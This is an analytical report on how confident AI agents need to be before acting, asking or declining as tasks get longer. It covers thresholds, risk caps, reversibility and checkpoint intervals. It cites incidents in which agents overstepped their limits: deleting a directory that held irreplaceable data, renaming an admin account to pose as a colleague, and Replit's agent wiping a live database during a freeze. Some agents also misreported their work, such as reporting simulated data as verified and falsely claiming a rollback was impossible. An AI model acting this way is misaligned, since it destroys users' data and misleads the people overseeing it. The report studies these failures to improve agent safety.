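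Agents rarely find such mistakes unprompted. Rahman and colleagues found that when nothing had visibly broken, agents caught their first mistake in only about one run in seven. In 84% of the failed software-engineering and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct on its own, so the end of the run gave no sign of a problem either.

Skipping a check can be sensible even when an unchecked mistake would take more steps to fix than the check itself. Suppose a check takes one step, while an unchecked mistake is discovered 20 steps later and forces the agent to redo 21. An agent that is right 99% of the time loses an average of 0.21 steps by not checking, which is less than the one step the check takes. But an agent that overestimates its accuracy would skip checks that it needs.

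This evidence about confidence is indirect, because the studies looked at whether agents verified their assumptions and noticed their mistakes but did not measure how sure they were. Expressing doubt is also not enough to prevent failure. In 14 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, an agent voiced uncertainty, for example by asking for verification, and no other agent acted on it. In another run, an agent responsible for verification noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

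### Harm outside the task

Outside harm, written L, is damage beyond the loss of the task. For example, a payment to the wrong account loses the same money whether 5 or 500 steps remain. In a single-prize task, the loss from an absorbing error is therefore W + L, and only W depends on the remaining steps.

Longer tasks can still lead to more outside harm, because the agent has more chances to cause it. If an agent makes ten payments of $5,000, each with a 1% chance of going to the wrong account, the expected harm is $500. With 100 payments, it is $5,000. If the agent instead makes ten payments and spends another 90 steps only reading documents, the expected harm stays at $500.

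Agents may also be more likely to take harmful actions in longer tasks. Rahman and colleagues' audit flagged 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible. Many came late in long runs, when an agent was running short of working space and cleared files to keep going. This is too few cases to establish how the risk changes with length, especially since the two AI judges disagreed about how common unsafe actions were.

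### How real tasks mix these costs

One agent in Rahman and colleagues' study ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, so the deletion destroyed weeks of computation. The benchmark still counted the run as solved and gave the agent full credit, despite the severe harm done outside the task.

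Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent failed its task, never discovered its mistake and caused harm outside itself. The agent, working in a simulated software company, had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. Logged in to the company chat as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to someone else and waited 81 turns for an answer. It never got the code, and it left the account renamed. Only two of its 98 actions changed anything outside the agent. Returning the agent to an earlier saved state would have removed its false belief but not restored the account's name.

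Experiments with deliberate faults also point to a mixture. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) altered single steps in more than 100 automatically planned workflows and measured the effect on the final answer. Faults in the last step did the most damage, since no later step could correct them. Faults in the first step were the second most damaging, because a misread instruction could affect everything that followed. Faults in the middle did the least damage, as later steps often corrected them.

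Steps that combined many earlier results were also more vulnerable. The number of later steps that directly used a result made little difference. This is compatible with the account of rework above, because Ro and colleagues measured the accuracy of the final answer, and an error can take a lot of work to correct without affecting that accuracy.

The table compares the cost of a mistake under the four structures. It assumes a $100 prize, earnings of $1 per step, and $5,000 of outside harm. Errors are absorbing in the first two cases. The hidden error is discovered after 20 more steps or at the end of the task, whichever comes first, and redoing each step costs $1.

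| Steps still to come | One prize at the end | Value at each step | Hidden error | Outside harm alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $1 | $1 | $5,000 |
| 10 | $90 | $10 | $11 | $5,000 |
| 50 | $61 | $40 | $21 | $5,000 |
| 100 | $37 | $64 | $21 | $5,000 |
| 200 | $13 | $87 | $21 | $5,000 |

When a task mixes structures, one part of an error's cost can rise as the task proceeds while another falls. Suppose a bookkeeping agent earns $1 for each invoice it enters correctly and $100 for closing the accounts at the end of the month, and one error can corrupt the ledger for good. Whenever that error occurs, the agent loses between $100 and $101 in future earnings and the final payment combined. A larger final payment would make late errors cost more than early ones, and a smaller one would do the reverse. If the error also sends $5,000 to the wrong supplier, the outside harm is about 50 times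 the agent's own loss, at any point in the month.

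## How sure an agent should be before it acts, as tasks get longer

In a long task, the continuation value W and any outside harm L together replace the fixed penalty D in the single-step rule. The confidence an agent needs before acting rises or falls as W changes during the task.

### The rule for one step

Suppose that an error ends the task at once and nobody can repair it. An agent that acts keeps W with probability p and causes L with probability 1 − p, so acting is worth pW − (1 − p)L. An agent that asks relies on a helper who is right with probability h. Asking is worth hW − (1 − h)L, minus the asking cost c. The agent should therefore ask when

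(h − p)(W + L) > c, which is the same as p < h − c/(W + L).

The helper raises the chance of getting the step right by h − p. Asking for help is worthwhile when this increase, multiplied by the total loss from a mistake, W + L, is greater than c, the loss from asking. The agent should therefore act without asking when p is above h − c/(W + L).

Here p is 1 minus the step's hazard rather than the average success rate over all runs, because getting the step right doesn't help a run that has already failed.

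The confidence threshold for acting is never higher than h, the probability that the helper is right. If the helper is right 95% of the time and the agent 96%, asking makes an error more likely, even if it has no other drawback.

When a mistake could do great harm outside the task, stopping may be better than either acting or asking. Suppose a payment is the last step of a task worth $100, a payment to the wrong account does $5,000 of harm, a question costs $1 and the helper is right 98% of the time. Asking then brings an average gain of $98 from completing the task, an average loss of $100 from wrong payments and the $1 cost of the question, for a net loss of $3. An agent that is 97.5% sure would lose $27.50 on average by acting alone. Stopping gains and loses nothing, so the agent should not make the payment.

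Other researchers have reached rules of nearly the same form. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, studies a small language model that can pass a question to a larger one. At its last chance to do so, the small model should pass the question on if its probability of being right is at most q − γ/L, where q is the larger model's success rate, γ is the penalty for handing over, and L is the total loss from a wrong answer. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (2021) compares the value of letting an algorithm make the current decision with the value of deferring it, minus a fixed penalty. Both values account for possible later deferrals.

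### Working backwards from the last step

W depends on what the agent will do later, including the questions it will ask, so the calculation has to start at the last step, which has no later steps to account for, and work backward.

Suppose an agent has three steps left in a task with a $100 prize, and mistakes cause no outside harm. It can ask a helper who is always right, and each question costs $2. The agent is 97% sure of the next step, 90% sure of the one after it and 99% sure of the last.

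At the last step, W is the $100 prize, so the threshold is 1 − 2/100, or 0.98. The agent is 99% sure, so it should act, and reaching this step is worth $99. At the middle step, W is that $99 and the threshold is about 0.980. The agent is only 90% sure, so it should ask, and reaching this step is worth $99 − $2, or $97. At the first step, W is $97 and the threshold is about 0.979. The agent is 97% sure, so it should ask again, which makes the whole task worth $95.

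Planned questions lower W, because the agent must pay for them if the run survives. *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (2025) expresses this as a ratio. The agent should ask when the gain in success, divided by the extra help used, exceeds the price of help. In the example, asking now raises the chance of success by 2.97 percentage points. It adds 1.03 questions on average, which is the question asked now plus 0.03 because the chance of reaching the middle step and asking there rises from 97% to 100%. The ratio is about 0.029. A question costs $2, or 0.02 of the prize, so asking is worthwhile.

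Real tasks don't come with a table of success rates, so W has to be estimated. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) estimated it by experiment. They saved the state of a simulated tool-use environment at 1,036 decision points. From each point they tried every permitted kind of action (asking the user, searching, making a reversible change or making an irreversible one), then let the agent finish the task. They scored the 3,115 outcomes by success, with deductions for interaction and for irreversible actions taken without authorisation. These three terms correspond roughly to W, c and L.

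A small controller trained on these scores improved the agents' overall results by up to 0.0575 on the environment's own scale. It worked best when it handed control back after choosing the same kind of action three times in a row. Each trial had measured one intervention followed by the agent's usual behaviour, so the scores did not measure the value of intervening repeatedly, where the value of each choice depends on the choices that follow it.

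### How the threshold moves

If a question costs $1 and the helper is always right, the threshold is 0.967 when W is $30 and 0.989 when W is $90. Adding $1,000 of outside harm raises it to about 0.999 in both cases.

The next table applies the rule to the earlier single-prize and step-by-step tasks, with the same $100 prize, $1 per step and 1% chance of error at each later step. A question still costs $1. The last column keeps the $100 prize but assumes that only the current step could also do $5,000 of outside harm.

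| Steps still to come | One prize at the end | Value at each step | One prize, with outside harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 0 | 0.9998 |
| 10 | 0.989 | 0.904 | 0.9998 |
| 50 | 0.983 | 0.975 | 0.9998 |
| 100 | 0.973 | 0.984 | 0.9998 |
| 200 | 0.925 | 0.988 | 0.9998 |

If the only reward comes from finishing the task, the confidence an agent needs before acting starts lower in longer tasks and rises as the end approaches. If the agent earns value at each step, this threshold is highest at the start, and it starts higher in longer tasks. Task length barely affects the threshold when the main concern is harm outside the task.

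An agent with the same confidence should therefore behave differently in different tasks. Suppose it is 98% sure of a step. With 100 steps to come, it should act if it is working towards a single reward, but ask if it earns rewards as it goes. With ten steps to come, it should ask in the first case and act in the second.

The threshold also depends on how reliable the agent is on later steps. If its error rate on those steps fell from 1% to 0.1%, the single-prize threshold with 100 steps to come would rise from 0.973 to 0.989. A better agent should therefore require more confidence before acting, although it will also reach that level more often.

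### A task with easy and hard steps

How many questions an agent should ask, and how much they help in total, depend on how its confidence varies from step to step, so the threshold alone determines neither. Suppose 90% of the steps are easy, and the agent gets each one right with probability 0.999. The other 10% are hard, and it gets each of those right with probability 0.9. Suppose also that steps fail independently, that the task cannot recover from any error, and that a perfect helper can take over the hard steps.

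A 10-step task has nine easy steps and one hard one. Without help, the agent succeeds with probability 0.999⁹ × 0.9, or 0.892. With help on the hard step, that probability rises to 0.999⁹, or 0.991, so asking for help once adds 0.099. The table repeats the calculation for longer tasks.

| Steps | Requests | Success without help | Success with help | Gain | Gain per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
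| 10 | 1 | 0.892 | 0.991 | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.319 | 0.914 | 0.595 | 0.060 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.00001 | 0.406 | 0.406 | 0.004 |

Help adds more to a 100-step task than to a 10-step task because the shorter one would probably have succeeded anyway. The gain peaks at 0.74, at about 240 steps, then shrinks because the easy steps start to cause failures that the helper doesn't prevent. The gain per request falls over the whole range, because each request in a longer task protects against a smaller share of the total risk.

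These results change if the prize grows with the task. At $1 per step, help adds $0.99 to the 10-step task, $59.50 to the 100-step task and $406 to the 1,000-step task, or $0.99, $5.95 and $4.06 per request. The gain per request now rises with length at first, peaks at $7.41 at about 240 steps, and then declines. The total gain eventually falls too. It is only about $200 at 3,000 steps, because the agent has just a 7% chance of getting all the easy steps right.

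Whether help is worth more on a longer task depends on how the prize grows with task length, how long the task already is, and whether we measure the value of all the requests together or of each one.

These gains assume that the agent asks at every hard step, which is not always the best plan. Suppose the 1,000-step task has a fixed prize of $100, each question costs $1, every tenth step is hard, and an error ends the task at once. Working backwards from the last step shows that the agent should ask only at the last 62 hard steps. At the first 38, W is below $10, so a 10% risk of losing it is an expected loss of less than $1, which is less than the cost of a question. The agent should proceed without asking at those steps, even though it has only a 1.3% chance of getting through that part of the task without an error.

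### Why requests reinforce each other

In the 100-step task, covering one hard step adds 0.091 to the chance of success if the other nine hard steps are also covered, but only 0.035 if none of them is, because the task will then probably fail at one of those nine anyway.

An agent that considers its questions separately can therefore go badly wrong. Suppose the prize is $100 and the agent can ask ten questions at $4 each. Asking just one adds $3.50 to its expected winnings compared with never asking, so the agent turns it down. It rejects the other nine for the same reason and has a 32% chance of success. Asking all ten would add $59.50 and cost at most $40. Working backwards avoids the mistake because each W is calculated on the assumption that the agent will ask at later steps where asking is worthwhile.

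Economists have studied the same pattern in production. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, aleximas explains that Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory considers products that have value only if every step goes well. Making slightly fewer errors per task then makes a worker far more productive, because the improvements multiply. Gans and Goldfarb show in *O-Ring Automation* that automating one such task changes the return to automating the others, so a firm may need to automate several together. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) find in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring ones.

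The reinforcement requires the hard steps to fail for separate reasons. Suppose instead that all ten depend on one uncertain fact, such as which of two accounts the user wants to charge, and the agent has a 90% chance of being right about it. Without help, the agent then completes the 100-step task 82% of the time. Asking one question resolves all ten steps and raises the success rate to 91%, so the other nine questions would add nothing.

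In the 1,000-step version, one such question adds 0.041 to the chance of success, ten times the average gain per request in the table. Lin and colleagues found that errors in real runs are somewhat correlated, so most tasks probably lie between these extremes. An agent that can tell which doubts share a cause should ask about those early, even in a long task with a single reward.

### When the agent can wait and see

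In the cases so far, acting on a wrong guess ruined the task immediately. But an agent that is only drafting an answer can keep working, learn more about whether the draft is going well, and hand the task over later, losing only the extra work.

Shaikh simulated this case with 40-step tasks. The small model was right 60% of the time and the larger one 90%. The penalty for handing over to the larger model was 15% of the penalty for a wrong answer, and the penalty for each further step was 0.2% of it. The best policy was to hand over only if the small model's estimated chance of success fell below a threshold. That threshold stayed between 0.02 and 0.08 for almost the whole task, then jumped to 0.75 at the final step, when no more evidence could arrive.

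Shaikh claimed that such thresholds always rise as the end approaches, but later withdrew the claim. When each step costs ten times as much, the threshold is close to 1 for the first 20 steps, falls to about 0.20 near step 37 and then rises again. Early on, finishing the draft is so expensive that handing over is almost always better. Near the end, little work remains, so it may be worth seeing how the draft turns out.

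A rule that ignores the option of waiting does worse. In the version with a small penalty per step, a model that compared only "hand over now" with "finish alone" handed over 68% of questions and reached 93.4% accuracy. The best policy handed over 40% and reached 96.0%. Such differences would probably be smaller in practice, because the simulated larger model was equally reliable on easy and hard questions.

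An agent can also wait by searching for the answer before it asks. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyses an agent that can search for missing information or ask a person for a fee. The best policy is to ask after a certain number of failed searches. In one example, the agent should ask at once if the fee is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60.

Like the single-step rule, these rules depend on accurate confidence. Shaikh bounds the extra loss from misestimating the chance of success at the loss from a wrong answer times the average size of the estimation error. When Shaikh made 30% of the wrong drafts in the simulation look just like right ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The share of questions the model handed over also fell, from 47% to 37%, even though it needed more help. A better threshold could not have corrected this.

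### Capping the total risk

An organisation may prefer to cap the chance that the whole task fails at d. The chance that at least one step fails is never more than the sum of the steps' separate chances of failure, however the steps depend on one another. An agent can therefore stay within the cap by giving each of n steps an equal share, d/n, and acting alone on a step only when it is at least 1 − d/n sure of that step.

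With total risk capped at 5%, the required confidence at each step is 0.995 in a 10-step task, 0.9995 in a 100-step task and 0.99995 in a 1,000-step task. Under this risk-budget rule, longer tasks always require more confidence at each step. This is true even for tasks with a single prize, where the expected-value rule requires less confidence at the first step as the task gets longer.

The two rules give different thresholds because the risk budget doesn't depend on what the task is worth or what a question costs. With a perfect helper, the thresholds match only if a mistake costs cn/d. For $1 questions and a 5% cap, that is $200 in a 10-step task and $2,000 in a 100-step task. Using the risk-budget rule in effect treats a mistake as ten times as costly in a task ten times as long.

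Dividing the risk cap equally among steps can also make the agent ask more often than necessary. In the 100-step task with easy and hard steps, even an easy step has a 0.1% chance of failure, twice its share of 0.05%, so the agent would have to ask at every step. It could meet the same cap by asking at the ten hard steps and 40 of the easy ones, then handling the other 50 easy steps alone at a total risk of 5%. With this approach, the agent would ask only once in the 10-step task but about 950 times in the 1,000-step task, where it can still handle only 50 easy steps alone.

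*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) tracks how much of the budget remains instead of using fixed shares. Before each step, the system estimates how bad the result could be in unfavourable cases and allows the step if the estimate is less than the remaining budget. If the estimate equals the remaining budget, the system allows the step and then ends the work. If the estimate is higher, the system rejects the step, restores the previous state and looks for another action.

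The expected-value rule is suitable when someone can quantify the harm of a failure and the burden of a question, especially if the work recurs often enough for the average to matter. A cap on the failure rate is a better fit when failures must stay rare however many questions that takes, or when nobody can quantify the harm. But a long task may not be able to meet the cap even if the helper decides every step. If the helper is right 99.9% of the time, a 100-step task will still fail about 10% of the time.

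Guaranteeing a cap on wrong actions usually requires a margin for uncertainty about the agent's reliability. In *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), three language models debate a multiple-choice question for up to four rounds. The system acts on their answer once a cautious estimate of its reliability is high enough, and otherwise passes the question to a person. On the datasets where the system acted, its wrong actions used only 9–12% of the permitted budget, partly because Wang and colleagues chose budgets that kept usage at or below 10% on training data. A user who wants a 1% rate of wrong actions from such a method might have to set a budget of around 10%.

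### One cutoff for the whole task

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to control the risk of a whole task without dividing that risk among the steps. Its system, KnowNo, is for robots that plan with a language model. At each step the model lists up to four possible actions, plus "an option not listed here", and scores each one. The robot keeps every option whose score reaches a cutoff. If one option remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks a person to choose.

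The cutoff comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets cutoffs using past cases with known answers. For a single decision, the method finds a score that the right answer reached in a chosen share of past cases, such as 75%. It assumes that past and new cases come from the same source. Steps within a task don't meet this condition, because each action affects what the robot sees next.

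KnowNo therefore treats the whole task as one case and gives it the lowest score among its correct actions. If the correct actions in a three-step task scored 0.9, 0.3 and 0.7, the task scores 0.3. KnowNo then sets the cutoff so that 75% of the example tasks reach it, with a small adjustment for the limited number of examples. In about 75% of new tasks, the options that meet the cutoff will then include the right action at every step, so a person who answers the robot's questions correctly can guide it through the task. This holds however the steps depend on one another, as long as new tasks resemble the 400 or so used to set the cutoff.

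Ren and colleagues consider it too conservative to add up separate risks for each step. Their method reduces requests for help the most when difficult steps are concentrated in the same tasks. If each step were equally and independently likely to be difficult, each would need a success rate of about 1 − d/n, as in the risk-budget rule. A longer task has more chances to contain a low score, so the cutoff falls, more options remain and the robot asks for help more often.

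In one test, a real robot arm had to sort three toy food items according to a person's preferences, only some of which it knew. With a target success rate of 75%, it succeeded in 74% of trials, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. It asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. A simpler method with the same planning accuracy asked at 72% of steps and in every trial.

An agent has to ask for help much more often to meet a stricter target. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) used the same kind of cutoff for a small language model that moved objects around a simulated grid. The table gives the share of steps at which the model asked for help after ordinary training and after training designed to reduce requests.

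| Required task success | Ordinary training | Training to reduce requests |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% |

Special training helped most when the success target was lower. The ordinary model completed 76% of its tasks without help at the 85% target but only 38% at the 96% target. At the 85% target, it succeeded in 96% of tasks, so it could have met the target with fewer questions.

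*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) extends the idea to software agents. It combines signs of trouble at each step, such as tool errors or disagreements between tools, into one score for the run, and uses complete past runs to set the cutoff for that score. It scores the whole run rather than only the final answer because an agent can give an acceptable answer after a faulty search or tool call.

KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the person always gives correct help, which amounts to setting h to 1. It also leaves out c. A user who asks for 96% success instead of 85% gets it, but the method doesn't show whether the extra questions were worth the person's time.

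### Declining the whole task

An agent can decline a task before taking the first step. To decide, it can work backwards from the last step to calculate the value of starting and then following the best possible plan. It should start only if that value exceeds the value of the resources the work would use.

In the 1,000-step task with a $100 prize and $1 questions, the best plan was to take chances at the first 38 hard steps and ask at the rest. This plan is worth only 13 cents before computing costs. The agent would take about 97 steps on average before finishing or making an error, so at one cent of computing per step it would spend about 97 cents to gain 13, and it should decline the task. The 100-step version is worth about $82 at the same prices, so the agent should start it.

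Declining early also avoids leaving work half done, as when a booking agent gives up after cancelling a flight.

This decision requires an estimate of the agent's chance of completing the whole task. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether language models can make such estimates by offering them a series of nine contracts to solve programming problems. A model earned $1 for each success and lost $1 for each failure, so it should have accepted only the problems it had more than a 50% chance of solving. The researchers chose the problems so that each model could solve half of them. Accepting or declining every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable problems would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

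All the models overestimated their chances. Their decisions were roughly consistent with their own estimates, so the poor results came mainly from the estimates. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and began accepting only about half the contracts. Its profits rose mostly because it became more cautious, as it was no better at telling which problems it could solve. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts and made almost no profit.

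Overestimates can be even larger on longer tasks. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked models to estimate their chances of success on 100 programming tasks that required changes to several files. Before any attempt, Gemini 3 Pro estimated its chances at 99% on average, but it succeeded only 22% of the time. An agent that relied on these estimates would almost never decline a task.

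Estimates made before starting were no worse at ranking tasks than estimates made after reviewing the finished work. In pairs of one task that GPT-5.2-Codex completed and one that it failed, it rated the completed task higher 62% of the time before starting and 58% of the time afterwards. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 64% and 55%. These differences could be due to chance, but they give no reason to delay the decision until the work is done.

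Training can help an agent predict failure earlier. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model for stating a confidence at each step that matched the eventual result. In simulated household tasks, its first-step confidence ranked successful attempts above failed ones 64–70% of the time, up from 56%. The improvement came from identifying which tasks were too hard. First-step confidence still could not predict which of several attempts at the same task would succeed, so it was better suited to declining tasks than to deciding when to ask during one.

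A brief trial can provide much of the same information without special training. After the untrained model had seen the results of its first actions, its confidence separated easy tasks from hard ones fairly well. Attempting only the half of the tasks with the highest average confidence over the first three steps would have raised its success rate from 20% to 36%, and the special training did not improve on that. A brief trial makes sense only if the agent's first few steps can be undone or change nothing.

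## Errors that can be undone and errors that cannot

Many errors do not end the task for good, although the thresholds in the previous section mostly assume that they do. In *When to Intervene?*, agents using desktop software repaired more than half of their errors without help. If an agent can restore what it broke, a mistake adds only the repair and the repeated work, however valuable the rest of the task is.

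Reversibility has two parts: what it costs to undo an action, and how long undoing it remains possible.

| Wrong action | Way to undo it | Cost | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the wrong file | Close it | A few seconds | None |
| Deleting a database that has a backup | Restore the backup | Some hours of work, plus any data added since the backup | Until the backup expires |
| Sending an email to the wrong person | Cancel it before it leaves; after that, only apologise | Nothing at first, then whatever the disclosure costs | Often a few seconds |
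| Transferring money to the wrong account | Ask the bank or the recipient to return it | A fee, or the whole sum | Until the recipient spends it |

*Revisable by Design* (2026) counts an action as irreversible if no remedy exists or if the remedy is prohibitively expensive. It also gives each task a "reversibility ratio", which depends on the agent's tools and is known before the work starts. Time limits complicate this ratio, because deleting a database becomes irreversible when the backup expires, even though the agent's tools are the same.

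The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) observes that payments and messages often have no literal undo because the agent does not own the systems it has changed. Restarting an agent from an earlier point can make things worse if the agent repeats a payment that has already gone through. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey provide any way to roll back.

### How a chance of recovery changes the stakes

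Let r be the cost of undoing a mistake, and u the probability that someone notices it and undoes it in time. If nobody does, the loss is W + L, the continuation value plus any outside harm. A wrong action then costs, on average,

D = ur + (1 − u)(W + L).

Suppose an agent is about to delete a database that it believes is an unused copy. If it is wrong, the mistake would cost $200 of an engineer's time if the data can be restored from a backup, and $50,000 if the data is lost for good. Asking first costs $10 and always gets the right answer.

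| Chance of recovery (u) | Average cost of a wrong deletion | Confidence needed to act without asking |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $200 | 0.95 |
| 99% | $698 | 0.986 |
| 90% | $5,180 | 0.998 |
| 0% | $50,000 | 0.9998 |

A backup greatly reduces the need for caution only if it is reliable. Even with a 99% chance of recovery, the 1% of cases in which recovery fails account for $500 of the $698 expected cost.

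Longer tasks can lower the chance of recovery. Suppose backups last seven days and nobody inspects the agent's work until it finishes. In a one-week task, the engineer can reverse any wrong deletion. In a 30-day task, if the deletion is equally likely on any day, there is only a 23% chance that the backup still exists when the task ends. Inspecting the work once a week would let the engineer reverse any wrong deletion again, even if the agent were no more reliable.

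### Agents can misjudge what is reversible

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an AI coding agent from the software company Replit when it deleted a live database. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, and that the deletion happened during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he tried one anyway and recovered the data.

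The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, a Replit spokesperson said that saved checkpoints had made the recovery possible and that the agent had "hallucinated" when it said recovery was impossible. Replit has since made the agent search the documentation before it answers such questions.

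In this case the agent was too pessimistic, and only after the damage was done. That error can still do harm, because a person who believes the data is gone may stop looking and let the backup expire. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's claim if he had known more about how these systems behave.

Optimism before an action is more dangerous. An agent that believes recovery is certain will delete the database in the example above at 96% confidence. If the real chance of recovery is 90%, the expected loss is about $207, while asking a question costs $10. Beliefs about recovery probably affect what agents do, since *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) found that agents act more often when they can undo the action.

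The incident suggests that the people who set up an agent should not leave it to guess whether an action can be undone, though one case cannot show how often agents make this mistake. They can record in advance which actions are reversible, who can reverse them and until when, and they can test that the backups restore. Replit's changes included separating development databases from live ones, so that the same mistake would do less harm.

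### How often to check work that an agent can redo

A checkpoint is a saved and verified state that the work can return to. If an agent saves one every few steps, an error forces it to repeat at most the work done since the last one. Checking takes time, though, so the agent has to balance the time spent on checks against the time spent repeating work.

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) works out this balance exactly. A task has n steps, and each goes wrong independently with probability ε. After every k steps, a perfect checker examines the work, which takes as much work as cᵥ steps. If it finds an error, the agent returns to the last checkpoint and repeats all k steps.

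A stretch of k steps comes out right with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ, so it takes 1/(1 − ε)ᵏ attempts on average. Each attempt costs k steps of work plus one check, and the task contains n/k stretches. The expected total cost is therefore

T = (n/k)(k + cᵥ)(1 − ε)⁻ᵏ.

For a 200-step task with a 1% error rate and checks that cost as much as five steps, the formula gives:

| Steps between checks | Expected cost, in steps |
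|---|---|
| 1 | 1,212 |
| 5 | 421 |
| 10 | 332 |
| 20 | 306 |
| 40 | 336 |
| 100 | 574 |
| 200 (only at the end) | 1,530 |

Checking every step wastes effort on checks. If the only check is at the end, much of the work has to be repeated, because only 13% of attempts get through all 200 steps without an error. Any interval from 10 to 40 steps keeps the total effort within about 10% of the minimum, so the exact choice within that range matters little.

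When errors are rare and checks take little work, the best interval between checks is close to √(cᵥ/ε). Here the approximation gives about 22 steps, and the exact formula gives 20. The best interval does not depend on the task's length, n, which only multiplies the total work. With a check every 20 steps, the total work is about 1.53 steps for each step of the task, whether the task has 200 steps or 1,000.

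Cost grows much faster with task length when the only check comes at the end. Doubling the task from 200 to 400 steps doubles the cost to 611 with regular checks, but raises it from 1,530 to about 22,600 with a single final check. A 1,000-step task with regular checks costs slightly less than a 200-step task with one final check.

A longer task needs more checks in total, but not more frequent ones if the agent can redo its work and the checker is reliable. This is an important exception to the claim that longer tasks call for more caution. The best interval between checks does change with the agent's error rate, rising from 20 steps at a 1% error rate to about 68 at 0.1%.

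The square root comes from older work on computers that crash. J. W. Young's 1974 rule for how often to save a long computation gives an interval √2 times longer, or about 32 steps in this example. His interval is longer because a crash is noticed at once and destroys half an interval's work on average, while an agent's wrong step can go unnoticed until the next check, so that the whole interval's work is lost.

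### A test on GPT-6 Astra

Zhao and colleagues tested the formula on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model carried out chains of 16 calculations on 16-digit numbers, with each calculation starting from the previous result. The researchers estimated its error rate at 4.9% per step and used that rate to make forecasts before running new chains.

With no checks, they expected 44.8% of chains to succeed, and 51 out of 100 did. They then added a program that checked each stretch perfectly, and counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 steps. The formula correctly predicted that, of the intervals tested, checking every 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively would take the fewest total steps. When each check counted as one step and came every four steps, the predicted total was 24.4 steps and the measured total was 24.2.

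In a further test, the researchers fixed a rule for choosing among ways of checking, aiming to keep failures below 10%. Under this rule, they checked every four steps. On 100 new chains, this method used the fewest steps of those that met the target. One chain failed, and the number of steps used matched the forecast of 25.2.

The arithmetic results are strong, but the task was unusually easy to check. Separate software, whose work was not priced, had condensed each stretch of calculations into one formula, so checking a stretch required only its starting and final numbers. Few practical tasks have such a shortcut. For example, a person reviewing 20 changes to a website usually has to look at all 20.

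If the work of a check is purely proportional to the number of steps it covers, waiting doesn't reduce the total work of checking, so the best policy is to check every step. If each check also takes a fixed amount of work, waiting still helps. For example, if a check takes as much work as five steps, plus half a step for each step it covers, the best interval in the 1% example falls only from 20 steps to about 17.

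### When checks or repeated attempts fail

If a checker misses some errors, the chance of success again shrinks with every added stretch of the task. Suppose the checker accepts one faulty stretch in ten, and later checks do not catch what it missed. With a check every 20 steps and a 1% error rate per step, about 20% of 200-step tasks and 67% of 1,000-step tasks would still fail. Both failure rates are much lower than they would be without checking.

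One remedy is to combine two kinds of check. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, an agent makes an error on 5% of steps in a task of 1,020 steps. A perfect check of a whole stretch takes as much work as two steps. A quick check of a single step takes a fifth as much work as a step, but accepts 1% of wrong results and rejects 5% of right ones. Using only the perfect check takes about 1.81 steps' worth of work for each step of the task. Running the quick check twice on every step takes 1.63 and leaves about a 0.6% chance that the task fails. Running one quick check on every step, plus a perfect check every 51 steps, takes 1.41 and leaves no errors.

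The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but in the GPT-6 Astra test the error rate varied sharply from one calculation to another. Zhao and colleagues show that moderate variation does limited damage. If the hazard always stays between 0.5% and 2%, the 200-step task with checks every 20 steps takes between 276 and 374 steps on average, regardless of how the errors depend on one another.

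The hazard must also stay within those limits after each rollback, and this assumption is the most likely to fail. An agent that misreads an instruction may misread it the same way on every attempt. Returning to a checkpoint will not help with tasks that an agent fails every time, like those METR found for GPT-5.

An agent that fails repeatedly, however, probably has a lasting problem, such as a misunderstanding or missing information. With a 1% error rate per step, a 20-step stretch fails 18% of the time, so three failures in a row should happen by chance only about 0.6% of the time. After three failures, the agent should stop repeating the work and ask.

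### Where caution belongs

Most of an agent's steps only gather information, by reading files or looking up records. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked whether mistakes in those steps matter as much as mistakes in steps that change something. They used τ-Bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. For each run, they counted how many more or fewer actions of each kind the agent took than a successful reference run, then estimated how each mismatch affected the odds of success.

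| Model | Task set | Fall in odds per state-changing mismatch | Fall in odds per read-only mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 87% | 4% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Retail | 55% | 2% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Airline | 91% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Retail | 92% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Airline | 96% | 19% |

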